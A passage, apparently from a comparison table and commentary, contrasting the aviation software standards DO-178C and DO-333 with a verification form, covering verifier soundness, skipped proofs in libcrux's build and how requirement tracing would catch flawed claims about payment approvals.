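| Witness, faults rejected and faults missed | No direct equivalent, but the manufacturer analyses whether the requirements are complete and looks for unintended data flows and code that serves no requirement |
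| Conclusion supported | Under DO-178C, each software requirement traces back to a requirement for the aircraft system |

DO-333 is stricter than the form. It requires the manufacturer to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, whereas the form only lists the verifier among the trusted components. Following DO-333 would also have exposed the main problem in libcrux's build. Someone must confirm that the analysis results are correct and explain any discrepancies, which is impossible for a module whose proofs the build skips because there are no results to confirm.

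The form requires evidence that the proof would fail on a faulty system, which DO-333 doesn't prescribe. In aviation, tracing requirements partly serves this purpose. Claim A would be unlikely to pass, because no requirement about payments leads to it. Claim E could be traced to a requirement such as "a person approves each large payment", and a reviewer who compared the two carefully would notice the word "each".
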